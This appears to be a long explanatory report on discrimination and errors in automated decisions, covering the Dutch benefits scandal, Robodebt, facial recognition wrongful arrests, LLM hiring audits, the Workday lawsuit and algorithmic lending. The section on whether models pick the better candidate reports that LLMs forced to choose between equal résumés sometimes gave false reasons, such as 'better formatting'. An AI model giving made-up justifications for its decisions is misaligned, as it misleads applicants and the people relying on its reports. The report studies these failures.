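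The public learned about the algorithm in 2019, and the scandal later brought down the government. Parents recognised by the state as victims receive at least €30,000. The state had recognised 43,753 parents by the end of 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament. Those who had a full assessment received about €40,400 on average. This basic compensation totalled just over €1.7 billion, while the whole recovery operation, which also covers debts and further damage, had cost about €6.9 billion.

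The operation has also had serious problems. A quick first check turned away 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims. Courts ordered the recovery agency to decide a case by a set date 17,937 times, and it missed the deadline 14,083 times. By June 2026, more than 20,000 parents had claimed for further damage. The government hopes to have compensated everyone financially by the end of 2027.

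The number of victims is also in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven insiders and internal documents, reported that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). If that is right, nearly half of the recognised victims should not have qualified. The state secretary called the report incorrect and incomplete. The disagreement is partly about parents who lost their allowance for supposedly failing to answer a letter. She argues that the authority's postal records show only that it sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. Officials would have to reassess every parent to establish who would have qualified, and she refuses to put families through that again.

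The five criteria all describe what officials did to a family after picking it out, and none involves a risk score. Leysner's demand arrived a year before the system launched, so this model can't have caused it. Although the model helped determine who suffered, the recovery rules determined how much. If the authority had chosen families at random, it would have discriminated less but still ruined people over small mistakes. If it had reclaimed only the sums in doubt, a biased model would mostly have subjected foreign families to needless checks, which is unjust but seldom ruinous.

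### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the Department of Human Services ran the scheme from 2015 or 2016 until 2019 and looked for overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme compared two figures for a person's income and, if they differed, did a division. It was not AI, because it did not learn from data or make predictions.

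Self-Employed Australia, a campaign group, reproduces the royal commission's account of the process. The computer compared the income a recipient had reported to the department with the income the employer had declared to the tax office. If the figures differed, the recipient had to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not respond, could not explain it or accepted the employer's figure, the computer spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and recalculated the benefit for each one. The period was often the employment period the employer had given.

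The following example shows how this could produce a false debt. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Under simplified rules, she can earn A$300 a fortnight without penalty and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. Her employer gives the tax office one total for the year.

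| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$0 | A$250 |

On paper she now earns A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefit, which is A$700 over the limit and reduces her benefit by A$350. Over 13 fortnights this creates a debt of A$4,550, although she received what she was entitled to. Her earnings on paper are lower than her real earnings in the first half of the year, but this does not help her because she was not claiming benefit then.

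Averaging gives the right answer only for someone whose pay hardly changes. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the royal commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady pay. Students are particularly exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

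*Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee's report calling for a royal commission, estimates that the department raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

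The scheme's use of income averaging was publicly known. Critics were attacking the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, and Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017. When recipients appealed, the lower tier of the administrative tribunal rejected averaging many times, but the department kept using it for everyone else. The department stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt that rested even partly on averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

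The computer did what the department designed it to do, so the fault lay in the rule and in the people who kept it. The rule also shifted the burden of proof. The department no longer had to show that it had overpaid someone, and could wait for the recipient to find payslips that might be six years old. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, also blamed political incentives. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she writes that welfare fraud was minuscule but that ministers had given a very different impression for years, because anti-welfare rhetoric is "easy populism".

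Robodebt is relevant to AI because it shows that much of the harm from automated decisions doesn't require AI. A department that puts the burden of proof on claimants and ignores tribunal rulings would do similar damage with a more advanced model, and its mistakes might be harder to find. Whiteford could find Robodebt's flaw with arithmetic, but a self-learning model's errors may be spread across many weighted facts that nobody outside the agency can see.

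### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition

Police use facial recognition to identify people in photographs from crime scenes. The software turns a face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces in a database, such as past booking photos. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests such software, warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that these scores are not probabilities. A score of 0.95 does not mean there is a 95% chance that the two photos show the same person.

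Large databases make false matches more likely. If the software has a chance f of wrongly matching photos of two different people, and the database holds N people but not the person in the photograph, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f when that product is small (NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*). A search can therefore have a high chance of a false match even when the chance for each comparison is tiny. Some programs search differently, and their chance of a false match does not grow with the database.

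In an example from NIST, the database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software mistakes one woman for another once in 100,000 comparisons and one man for another once in 10 million, and it never confuses a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the database then has about a 20% chance of a false match, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though women make up only a fifth of the database.

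These figures apply when the software reports only faces above a set similarity score. Police have traditionally used no such threshold, and their systems return a fixed number of the most similar faces, whatever the scores. The culprit will usually be on the list if he is in the database and the photo is good. If he isn't in the database, the list is just as long, but everyone on it is the wrong person and only further investigation can clear them.

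In 2019 NIST found that most of the face recognition programs it tested worked better for some groups than for others. Its current results show that the best programs are very accurate and that several developers have reduced the gaps, but false matches are still generally more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young. With one program, the false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The gaps vary widely between programs. NIST estimates that one program falsely matches West African women about four times as often as Eastern European women, and another about 60 times as often. These tests used good-quality photos, and NIST says that poor photos may widen or narrow the gaps, depending on the program.

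Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, name fourteen people whom American police wrongly arrested between 2019 and 2025 after false facial recognition matches. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented some of the fourteen. The latest addition to their list is Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma. Someone had impersonated customers at banks in Maryland and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a security camera picture to a mailing list of police and private investigators. One recipient ran it through facial recognition and sent back Williams's name. The bank told police in one county that the match came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. It told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her.

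The detectives looked at the two photos and thought they showed the same woman. They did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland, and she had never been there. They also did not tell the court about the software when they applied for a warrant. Williams spent six months in jail.

Other cases on the list show the same lack of checking.

| Person and police force | Evidence that police overlooked or did not wait for |
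|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, Woodbridge, New Jersey (2019) | DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit (2019) | Tattoos covering both arms, unlike the suspect |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit (2023) | She was eight months pregnant |
| Trevis Williams, New York City (2025) | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Angela Lipps, Fargo, North Dakota (2025) | She lived far from the scene of the crime |

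In at least seven cases police did seek confirmation, by showing a witness a photo line-up. This is a much weaker check than it seems, because the software has searched a whole database for the face most like the suspect's, and police then place that face among others that resemble the suspect less. A witness will tend to pick it whether or not the person is guilty, and a detective who compares the two photos by eye will tend to see a match for the same reason. Unlike an alibi, a fingerprint or a phone record, neither judgment is independent evidence, since the software chose the person for the resemblance.

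Robert Dillon's arrest in August 2024 was based on a match and a line-up of this kind. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home (ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*). According to his lawsuit, the officer checked licence-plate readers and found no sign of Dillon's vehicles nearby around that time (Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026)). The ACLU says the officer left this out of the warrant request.

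Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over a bad cheque in 2024. He is not on the ACLU's list, so the number of known cases is at least fifteen. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). The suit also claims that the department's policy allowed officers to treat a face recognition match only as a lead.

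The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because few defendants learn that police used the software. Defendants who don't know about a match can't challenge it, and their cases aren't counted. Miami's police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, according to a Washington Post investigation that the AI Incident Database summarises. Fewer than 7% of the defendants were told about the software.

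Most of the known victims are Black, although Williams and Dillon are white. The imbalance could come from higher false match rates for Black faces, a database with more Black faces in it, or police running more searches for Black suspects. Under NIST's formula, each of these raises the number of false matches, and fifteen cases are too few to separate their effects.

Both the software and the police work contributed to these arrests. Maryland detectives would have had no reason to think of a woman in Oklahoma without the software, and an hour spent checking her whereabouts would have left them no reason to arrest her. Some of the reforms therefore target the police work and leave the software in use. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, another man its police wrongly arrested, Detroit no longer lets officers request a warrant based only on a match and a photo line-up, and Indiana has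 put a similar rule into law. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of the technology altogether.

### Would officials have done better without the software?

Defenders of these systems reply that people also make mistakes and discriminate. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that every technology makes some errors, that modern facial recognition is highly accurate, and that police and companies are less likely to buy the programs that did worst in NIST's tests. Witnesses have long picked innocent people out of line-ups, so if a good program leads police to the right person more often than a witness's memory does, banning it could lead to more wrongful arrests.

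The general point is sound, and the Dutch case supports it, since officials were already sending out ruinous demands in 2012. Amsterdam tested its own caseworkers and found that they were biased too, but such tests are unusual. To make the same comparison for facial recognition, researchers would need to know what share of arrests are wrong with and without it. Miami's figures don't provide this, because an arrest that ends without a conviction may still have been of the right person. NIST's tests don't provide it either, because they measure the software, not the investigation around it.

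In all three cases officials and software worked together, so the defence is also wrong to treat them as alternatives. The people who were supposed to catch the software's errors mostly passed them on. Detectives trusted a software match that came with no more explanation than an anonymous tip from another state, which they would have doubted.

Another difference is scale, since a prejudiced caseworker harms the people whose files she handles, while Robodebt applied one bad assumption to hundreds of thousands of people. But a uniform error is easier to undo. Australia could cancel every debt that relied on income averaging because it knew which calculation was wrong. The Dutch government has had to review the treatment of nearly 70,000 parents one at a time, because so much of the harm came from officials' decisions in individual files.

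## Do AI hiring tools discriminate?

Researchers measured hiring discrimination by employers long before software read applications, so they can compare the software's decisions with those of people. Some large language models give different answers when only the applicant's name changes. In the largest recent test, nearly all the models with a clear preference favoured Black and female names, whereas employers in field experiments had favoured white ones. Outsiders know much less about the commercial products that employers buy, and the main lawsuit over one of them has not reached trial.

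### Identical résumés, different names

Researchers test whether a name affects hiring decisions by sending employers made-up applications with equivalent qualifications, some under distinctively white names and others under distinctively Black names. A single rejection is little evidence that the name mattered, since the employer could have had many other reasons. Over thousands of applications, those other reasons even out between the two groups, and the remaining gap in callbacks is the effect of the name.

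Bertrand and Mullainathan pioneered the method in 2004 by answering job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of America's largest companies and found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white-sounding names. The smaller gap is the usual human baseline, though it measures the companies' responses, which may have involved software as well as people.

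### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues tested how LLMs screen job candidates. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. The researchers showed each model one candidate at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager. The model had to answer "yes" or "no", without explanation, to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

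In most pairs, the model accepts both candidates or rejects both, which gives no information about bias. The result depends on the discordant pairs, in which the model accepts one candidate and rejects the other. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, produced 1,396 discordant pairs out of 24,024. It accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named candidate in 443, so the callback gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

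A standard check, McNemar's test, asks whether so uneven a split could be luck. If race made no difference, discordant pairs should fall either way about equally often, like tosses of a coin. With b pairs going one way and c the other, the test computes:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Chance alone produces a value above 6.6 less than 1% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo's value is about 186. GPT-oss-120b, a later OpenAI model, has twice as many discordant pairs, but they split almost evenly, and its value is about 0.5.

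| Model and release date | Callback rate | Accepted only the white name | Accepted only the Black name | Gap in points (plus favours white names) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
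| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

Of the thirteen models released from 2024 on, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear preference either way. Two of the nine gaps could be due to chance, given the number of models tested. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models in that test favoured women, including Claude 3 Haiku, by 5.80 points.

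Gao and colleagues suspect that the cause is the further training developers give a model after it has learned from raw text. They think this training first overcorrected the bias in the text and has since moved models towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit that explanation, going from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But the newest model in the test, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names, and only one model dates from 2023. The reversal since GPT-3.5-turbo is well supported, but the drift back to neutrality is much less so. It is equally unfair for a white or a Black applicant to miss an interview because of their name.

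Names can affect a model's decisions even when its racial gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of the 48,048 candidates, or roughly 6,200. In 2,803 of those cases, it rejected the other candidate in the pair, whose application was identical apart from the name. Nearly half of the accepted candidates would therefore have been rejected under the other name, but these decisions did not consistently favor one race.

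The percentage-point gaps for GPT-3.5-turbo and human employers are also less comparable than they seem, because GPT-3.5-turbo accepted almost everyone. Its 2.12-point gap made white-named candidates only about 2% more likely than Black-named ones to get a callback, whereas the 3.2-point gap in the 2004 experiment made them 50% more likely. But GPT-3.5-turbo rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than white-named ones.

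### Why the tests disagree

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four newer or similar models and reported little or no name bias. They used 14 jobs from the Indian labour market and asked for scores out of 100 and shortlisting decisions. Surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes made no statistically significant difference to the scores or the decisions. A parallel test compared first names associated with five racial and ethnic groups. Three models, including GPT-oss-120b, showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29, so "little or no bias" understates the bias in that model. For example, it gave one surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

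An and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in a large experiment on several LLMs. According to Roy and colleagues, the models gave higher scores to candidates with women's names but lower scores to those with Black men's names when qualifications were comparable.

These findings need not contradict one another. Gao and colleagues report one racial gap per model, with men and women combined. If a model put Black men two points behind white men and Black women two points ahead of white women, the combined gap would be zero even though Black men would still lose interviews.

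Measured bias also depends on whether a model gives a score or a yes-or-no answer. When Roy and colleagues deleted three required qualifications from a résumé, Nemotron's average score fell for all 14 jobs, but it shortlisted the candidate less often for only two of them. Another model, MiniMax-M3, cut a software engineer's average score from 72 to 59.5 but still shortlisted him every time. Yes-or-no answers can therefore also hide a mild preference for certain names, which would still affect an employer's decisions if the employer ranked people by score.

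The order in which candidates appear can also affect models that compare them side by side. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. If a test always put the white-named candidate first, this order effect could look like racial bias or hide a real bias. In an audit covering hiring, lending and triage, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found that ties and order effects were about as large as the demographic effects they had set out to measure.

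The prompt also leaves out much of what a real employer would include. Gao and colleagues gave the models the company, job title, place and date, but no list of requirements and no limit on how many candidates to accept, which is why callback rates ran from 13% to 91%. Small preferences have far more chances to decide the outcome when a company can interview only five out of 200 people. Details of the job can also change the direction of a bias. When Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, made nine models choose between equally qualified candidates, the models picked white men least often. That gap shrank or reversed for a sales job whose title asked for a German speaker.

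Testing a model on its own can't establish what a commercial product does. The product may use a different model, withhold names from it, or reduce each résumé to a list of skills before comparing it with the job, and each employer may set its own cut-off. These differences don't guarantee a fairer result. Name tests change only the name on a résumé, so they can't detect harm caused by the rest of it. A product could pass every name test and still have a disparate impact, for example through a penalty for career gaps that falls mostly on mothers or on people who have been ill.

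### Do the models pick the better candidate?

Most audits of this kind compare groups without checking whether the model chose well. Castleman and colleagues mainly wanted to check this. They collected 186 real job descriptions and had LLMs write a résumé that met each job's requirements exactly. They then made worse versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and better versions by adding one to three that the employer preferred but didn't require. Each pair therefore had one better candidate, and the model under test could pick either or decline to choose.

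When the candidates differed by three qualifications, most of the nine models picked the better one at least 95% of the time. When they differed by only one, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, was right 87% or 93% of the time, depending on which LLM had written the résumés, and GPT-4o-mini was right 50% or 59% of the time. Such small differences are probably common when hundreds of qualified people apply for the same job. On real résumés from a Reddit forum, accuracy was about nine percentage points lower on average. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger and newer ones did better, so current models probably make fewer such mistakes.

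For the typical model, 93% of errors were cases in which it made no choice even though one candidate was better. An employer whose staff read those files would lose few good applicants to these errors. But many systems have to produce a ranking, which forces the model to choose even when it has no good basis for doing so.

When candidates were equally qualified, models made the opposite mistake. They should have declined to choose, but when the résumés hinted at race or sex, most models picked someone in more than 10% of pairs. They sometimes gave false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés had much the same layout. When the résumés signalled race and sex openly, for instance through an award from a Black professionals' association, models wrongly preferred the white man in 14% of such pairs, against an average of 24% for the other groups. GPT-5 was an exception, picking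 all the groups at nearly equal rates when forced to choose.

Hiring software can bias decisions even when, as employers often say, it only advises and a person decides. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment on résumé screening, Wilson and colleagues found that biased recommendations from an LLM changed reviewers' decisions. The same kind of automation bias let errors through in welfare offices and police stations. Reviewers also can't correct the software's mistakes on applications they never read. A recruiter who reads the top 40 of 400 applications can reject a weak candidate the software overrated, but she won't see a strong one it ranked 200th.

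### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known legal test of these tools is an American lawsuit against Workday, whose software companies use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and received a rejection each time, sometimes within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have served as a proxy for his race.

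Workday would not have been Mobley's employer, so he first had to show that discrimination law could apply to a software vendor. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* explains that the law covers agents as well as employers, and that an employer cannot avoid liability by delegating its hiring to someone else.

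The theory depends on what the software does. If a hospital tells a program to discard every applicant without a nursing licence, the program is only carrying out the hospital's decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools went further by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, and Lin found this plausible. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving the disparate impact claims.

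In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard for such a ruling a "low bar". Its only effect is that possible members receive a notice and may join, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined, but that number doesn't measure how many people the software harmed.

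Workday has lost most of its attempts to narrow the case. In March 2026 Lin confirmed that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims over age (Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*), and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that point early (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). On 22 June 2026 she let claims under California's discrimination law proceed, even for plaintiffs who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a vendor is directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are also liable. Lin also allowed a disability claim from a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer, who alleges that the software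 can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

None of these rulings finds that the software discriminates. On a motion to dismiss, a judge asks whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true. To win, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity between groups, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity.

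A Workday spokesperson told HR Dive that "the claims in the suit are false," that customers control their own hiring, and that the tools consider only job qualifications. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the application, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch it off. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing staff, so that it learns to prefer similar applicants. Workday disputes this too.

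In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and also asked her to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

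The comparison of employers is a reasonable argument against blaming software for every rejection. But it does not rule out an effect from the features, because it covers people who sued and leaves out the younger applicants who weren't rejected.

Mobley's own record of rejections is weak evidence for a similar reason. According to the plaintiffs, who cite a Workday witness, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance independently of the others, about one person in 2,700 would get no offers from 100 applications. Among people with a 3% chance each time, perhaps because the jobs were a poor match, about one in 21 would get none. With millions of applicants, many would have a record like Mobley's even if the software were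 fair.

Mobley's claim is still an allegation. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how often older and younger applicants of similar ability passed screening at employers that had the features switched on, or by running matched applications through the product. Workday says it tests its tools rigorously for harm to protected groups, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs' request for its bias-testing data, ruling that attorney-client privilege covers it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

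### One screener, many employers

Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If a large share of them used the same screening model, they would create an algorithmic monoculture, which can cause harm even if the model makes no more mistakes than the recruiters it replaces.

In the earlier example, ten employers each wrongly rejected one good applicant in five. If 1,000 good applicants apply to all ten, they receive 2,000 wrongful rejections. When the employers judge separately, each applicant gets about two of these on average, and almost everyone gets through somewhere. When all ten rely on one model and so make the same mistakes, they all reject the same 200 applicants and none of the other 800. An audit of any single employer would find the same error rate in both cases. The 200 could follow the usual career advice, such as applying more widely, without improving their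 chances. If the model made more mistakes about one protected group, members of that group would also be more likely to be shut out of all ten jobs.

Real hiring lies between these extremes, partly for reasons given in Workday's defence. According to the company, two different firms built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether and how to use them. Fewer than a fifth of the employers in Workday's comparison had any of the features switched on. Employers that use Workday's software therefore don't necessarily screen applicants in the same way. A tool may also rate the same person "low" for one job and "good" for another, because their skills match some jobs better than others.

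Buying from different vendors may not make employers' errors independent, though. When Castleman and colleagues tested nine models from five companies, more than half of the models erred together on 13% of résumé pairs that differed in educational credentials and 12% of pairs that differed in soft skills such as curiosity. That is several times the rate expected if models with the same average accuracy made errors independently. Some pairs were harder than others, which explains part of the overlap, but an applicant misjudged by one model still gains little if the next employer's model misjudges the same résumé.

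## Who is turned away or charged more for credit, housing and insurance?

Unlike a job applicant, a loan applicant can be accepted but charged more. Software that predicts loan defaults seems to narrow racial gaps in who gets a loan, but the evidence is mixed on gaps in what borrowers pay. In tests, some LLMs have recommended much worse terms for Black applicants, while many newer ones slightly favour them. Three American legal cases, over student loans, rented homes and care after a hospital stay, have so far led to two settlements, but no admission or judgment of wrongdoing over the software.

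### From a forecast to an interest rate

A lender has to cover the cost of the money it lends and its losses on loans that go bad. Let c be the cost of funds, p the borrower's chance of default, and L the share of the loan that the lender loses in a default. On a one-year loan, the lender breaks even when:

interest rate = (c + p × L)/(1 − p)

The formula divides by 1 − p because only borrowers who repay their loans pay interest. If c is 4% and L is 40%, a borrower with a 2% chance of default pays 4.9% interest, and one with a 10% chance pays 8.9%. Real lenders also add their running costs and a profit.

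Lenders stop lending above some level of risk, partly because a higher rate makes the loan harder to repay and so raises the chance of default. A lender might, for example, refuse everyone whose estimated chance of default is above 12%. A new forecasting model can therefore change who gets a loan as well as what each borrower pays.

### Better forecasts, wider gaps

Suppose a lender has 900 borrowers, 300 each with low, medium and high debts, and these groups default at rates of 2%, 3% and 10%. The lender's old model can only fit a straight line to these rates, so it gets all three wrong, while a more flexible model fits them exactly.

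| Debts | Old forecast | New forecast (correct) | Old interest rate | New interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 2% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Medium | 5% | 3% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| High | 9% | 10% | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Borrowers in the middle now pay about a point less, and everyone else pays about half a point more. Suppose also that the borrowers belong to two groups of 450 with the same average debts. Group A has 250 people in the middle and 100 at each end, while group B has 50 in the middle and 200 at each end. The new model lowers the price for 56% of group A and only 11% of group B, although neither model uses group membership. The old model put the average risk of each group at 5%, while the new one correctly puts it at 4.3% for A and 5.7% for B.

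Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues use a similar curve to explain how better technology can hurt a group whose members' circumstances vary more. *Predictably Unequal?* (2022) examines such effects in about 10 million American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. It compares a traditional statistical model with a random forest, a machine learning method that averages many decision trees and so picks up curved relationships and combinations of facts. The random forest improved one standard measure of fit by 14.3%. It rated about 65% of white and Asian borrowers as less risky than the traditional model had, but only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers, according to the researchers' summary on VoxEU.

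The random forest did not use race, but it could have inferred race from a combination of income, credit score and other facts. To check, the researchers first added race to the traditional model and then made that model more flexible. If the random forest had mainly been reconstructing race, adding race would have produced most of the gain in accuracy, but it produced less than 10%. Searching the inputs for proxies would therefore do little to reduce this gap.

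When the researchers simulated how lenders would use the forecasts, interest rates moved further apart between groups, but disadvantaged groups found it easier to get a loan. Both can happen because a new model can't make things worse for people the old one already rejected. If the old model gives 100 people a 15% risk of default, a lender with a 12% cut-off refuses them all. If a better model gives half of them an 8% risk and the other half a 22% risk, 50 people get a loan. However, the simulation is less reliable for previously rejected people than for existing borrowers, because its data came from loans that lenders had granted.

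People can reasonably disagree about whether the wider price gap is unfair. In the example, group B lost a discount that group A had been paying for. But if past discrimination left more people in group B in financial trouble, accurate pricing harms them a second time by charging them more.

### Loan officers and algorithms

Studies of actual lending support the finding on approvals. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* compared minority borrowers with otherwise identical white borrowers and found unequal access to loans, even at the same bank with the same loan officer. Automated underwriting, in which software assesses the application, was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. The software may not have caused these differences, because lenders that rely more on it may differ in other ways.

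*Consumer Lending Discrimination in the Fintech Era* is more favourable to software on cost. It uses the prices that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, set for taking on the risk of default, which helps to separate discrimination from differences in risk. Lenders charged Latino and African American borrowers 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on mortgages to buy a home, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 loan, and 3.6 more on refinancing. The extra interest came to $765 million a year nationwide. Online lenders' algorithms also discriminated, but 40% less than face-to-face lenders. One possible reason for the remaining gap is that lenders charge more to people who are less likely to shop around.

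Loan officers may also discriminate less than the raw figures suggest. In 2023 American lenders turned down 16.6% of Black and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants for conventional home-purchase loans (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Hidden in the Reasons*). *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential application data and found that credit scores, debts and other risk factors explained most of such gaps. One or two percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of that. If this is right, replacing loan officers with software would remove only a small part of the gap. The race-blind software that lenders already use also approves minority applicants less often, because they tend to have lower credit scores and larger debts relative to what they own or earn.

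### Would an LLM lend on equal terms?

LLMs may reproduce racial prejudices in their training text. Lenders don't normally let an LLM decide on loans, as Cook and Kazinnik (2025) acknowledge in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, so the results below come from experiments.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications, varying the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what rate. They repeated the test with added instructions, and with names or cities in place of a stated race.

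| What the prompt contained | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's race | 8.5 | 35 |
| Race, and an instruction to "use no bias" | About 0 | 14 |
| Race, and an instruction to obey fair-lending law | About 2.5 | About 25 |
| A distinctively Black or white name | 1.3 | 10 |
| A city with many or few Black residents | No clear gap | 6 |

All the gaps in the table disadvantaged Black applicants, and the largest were for people with weak credit. At a credit score of 654, the extra interest on an average loan would be about $35,700 over 30 years. Risk does not justify the difference. In a separate sample of real loans, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often, and GPT-4 Turbo's interest rates showed no racial gap after adjustment for credit risk when the prompt left out race.

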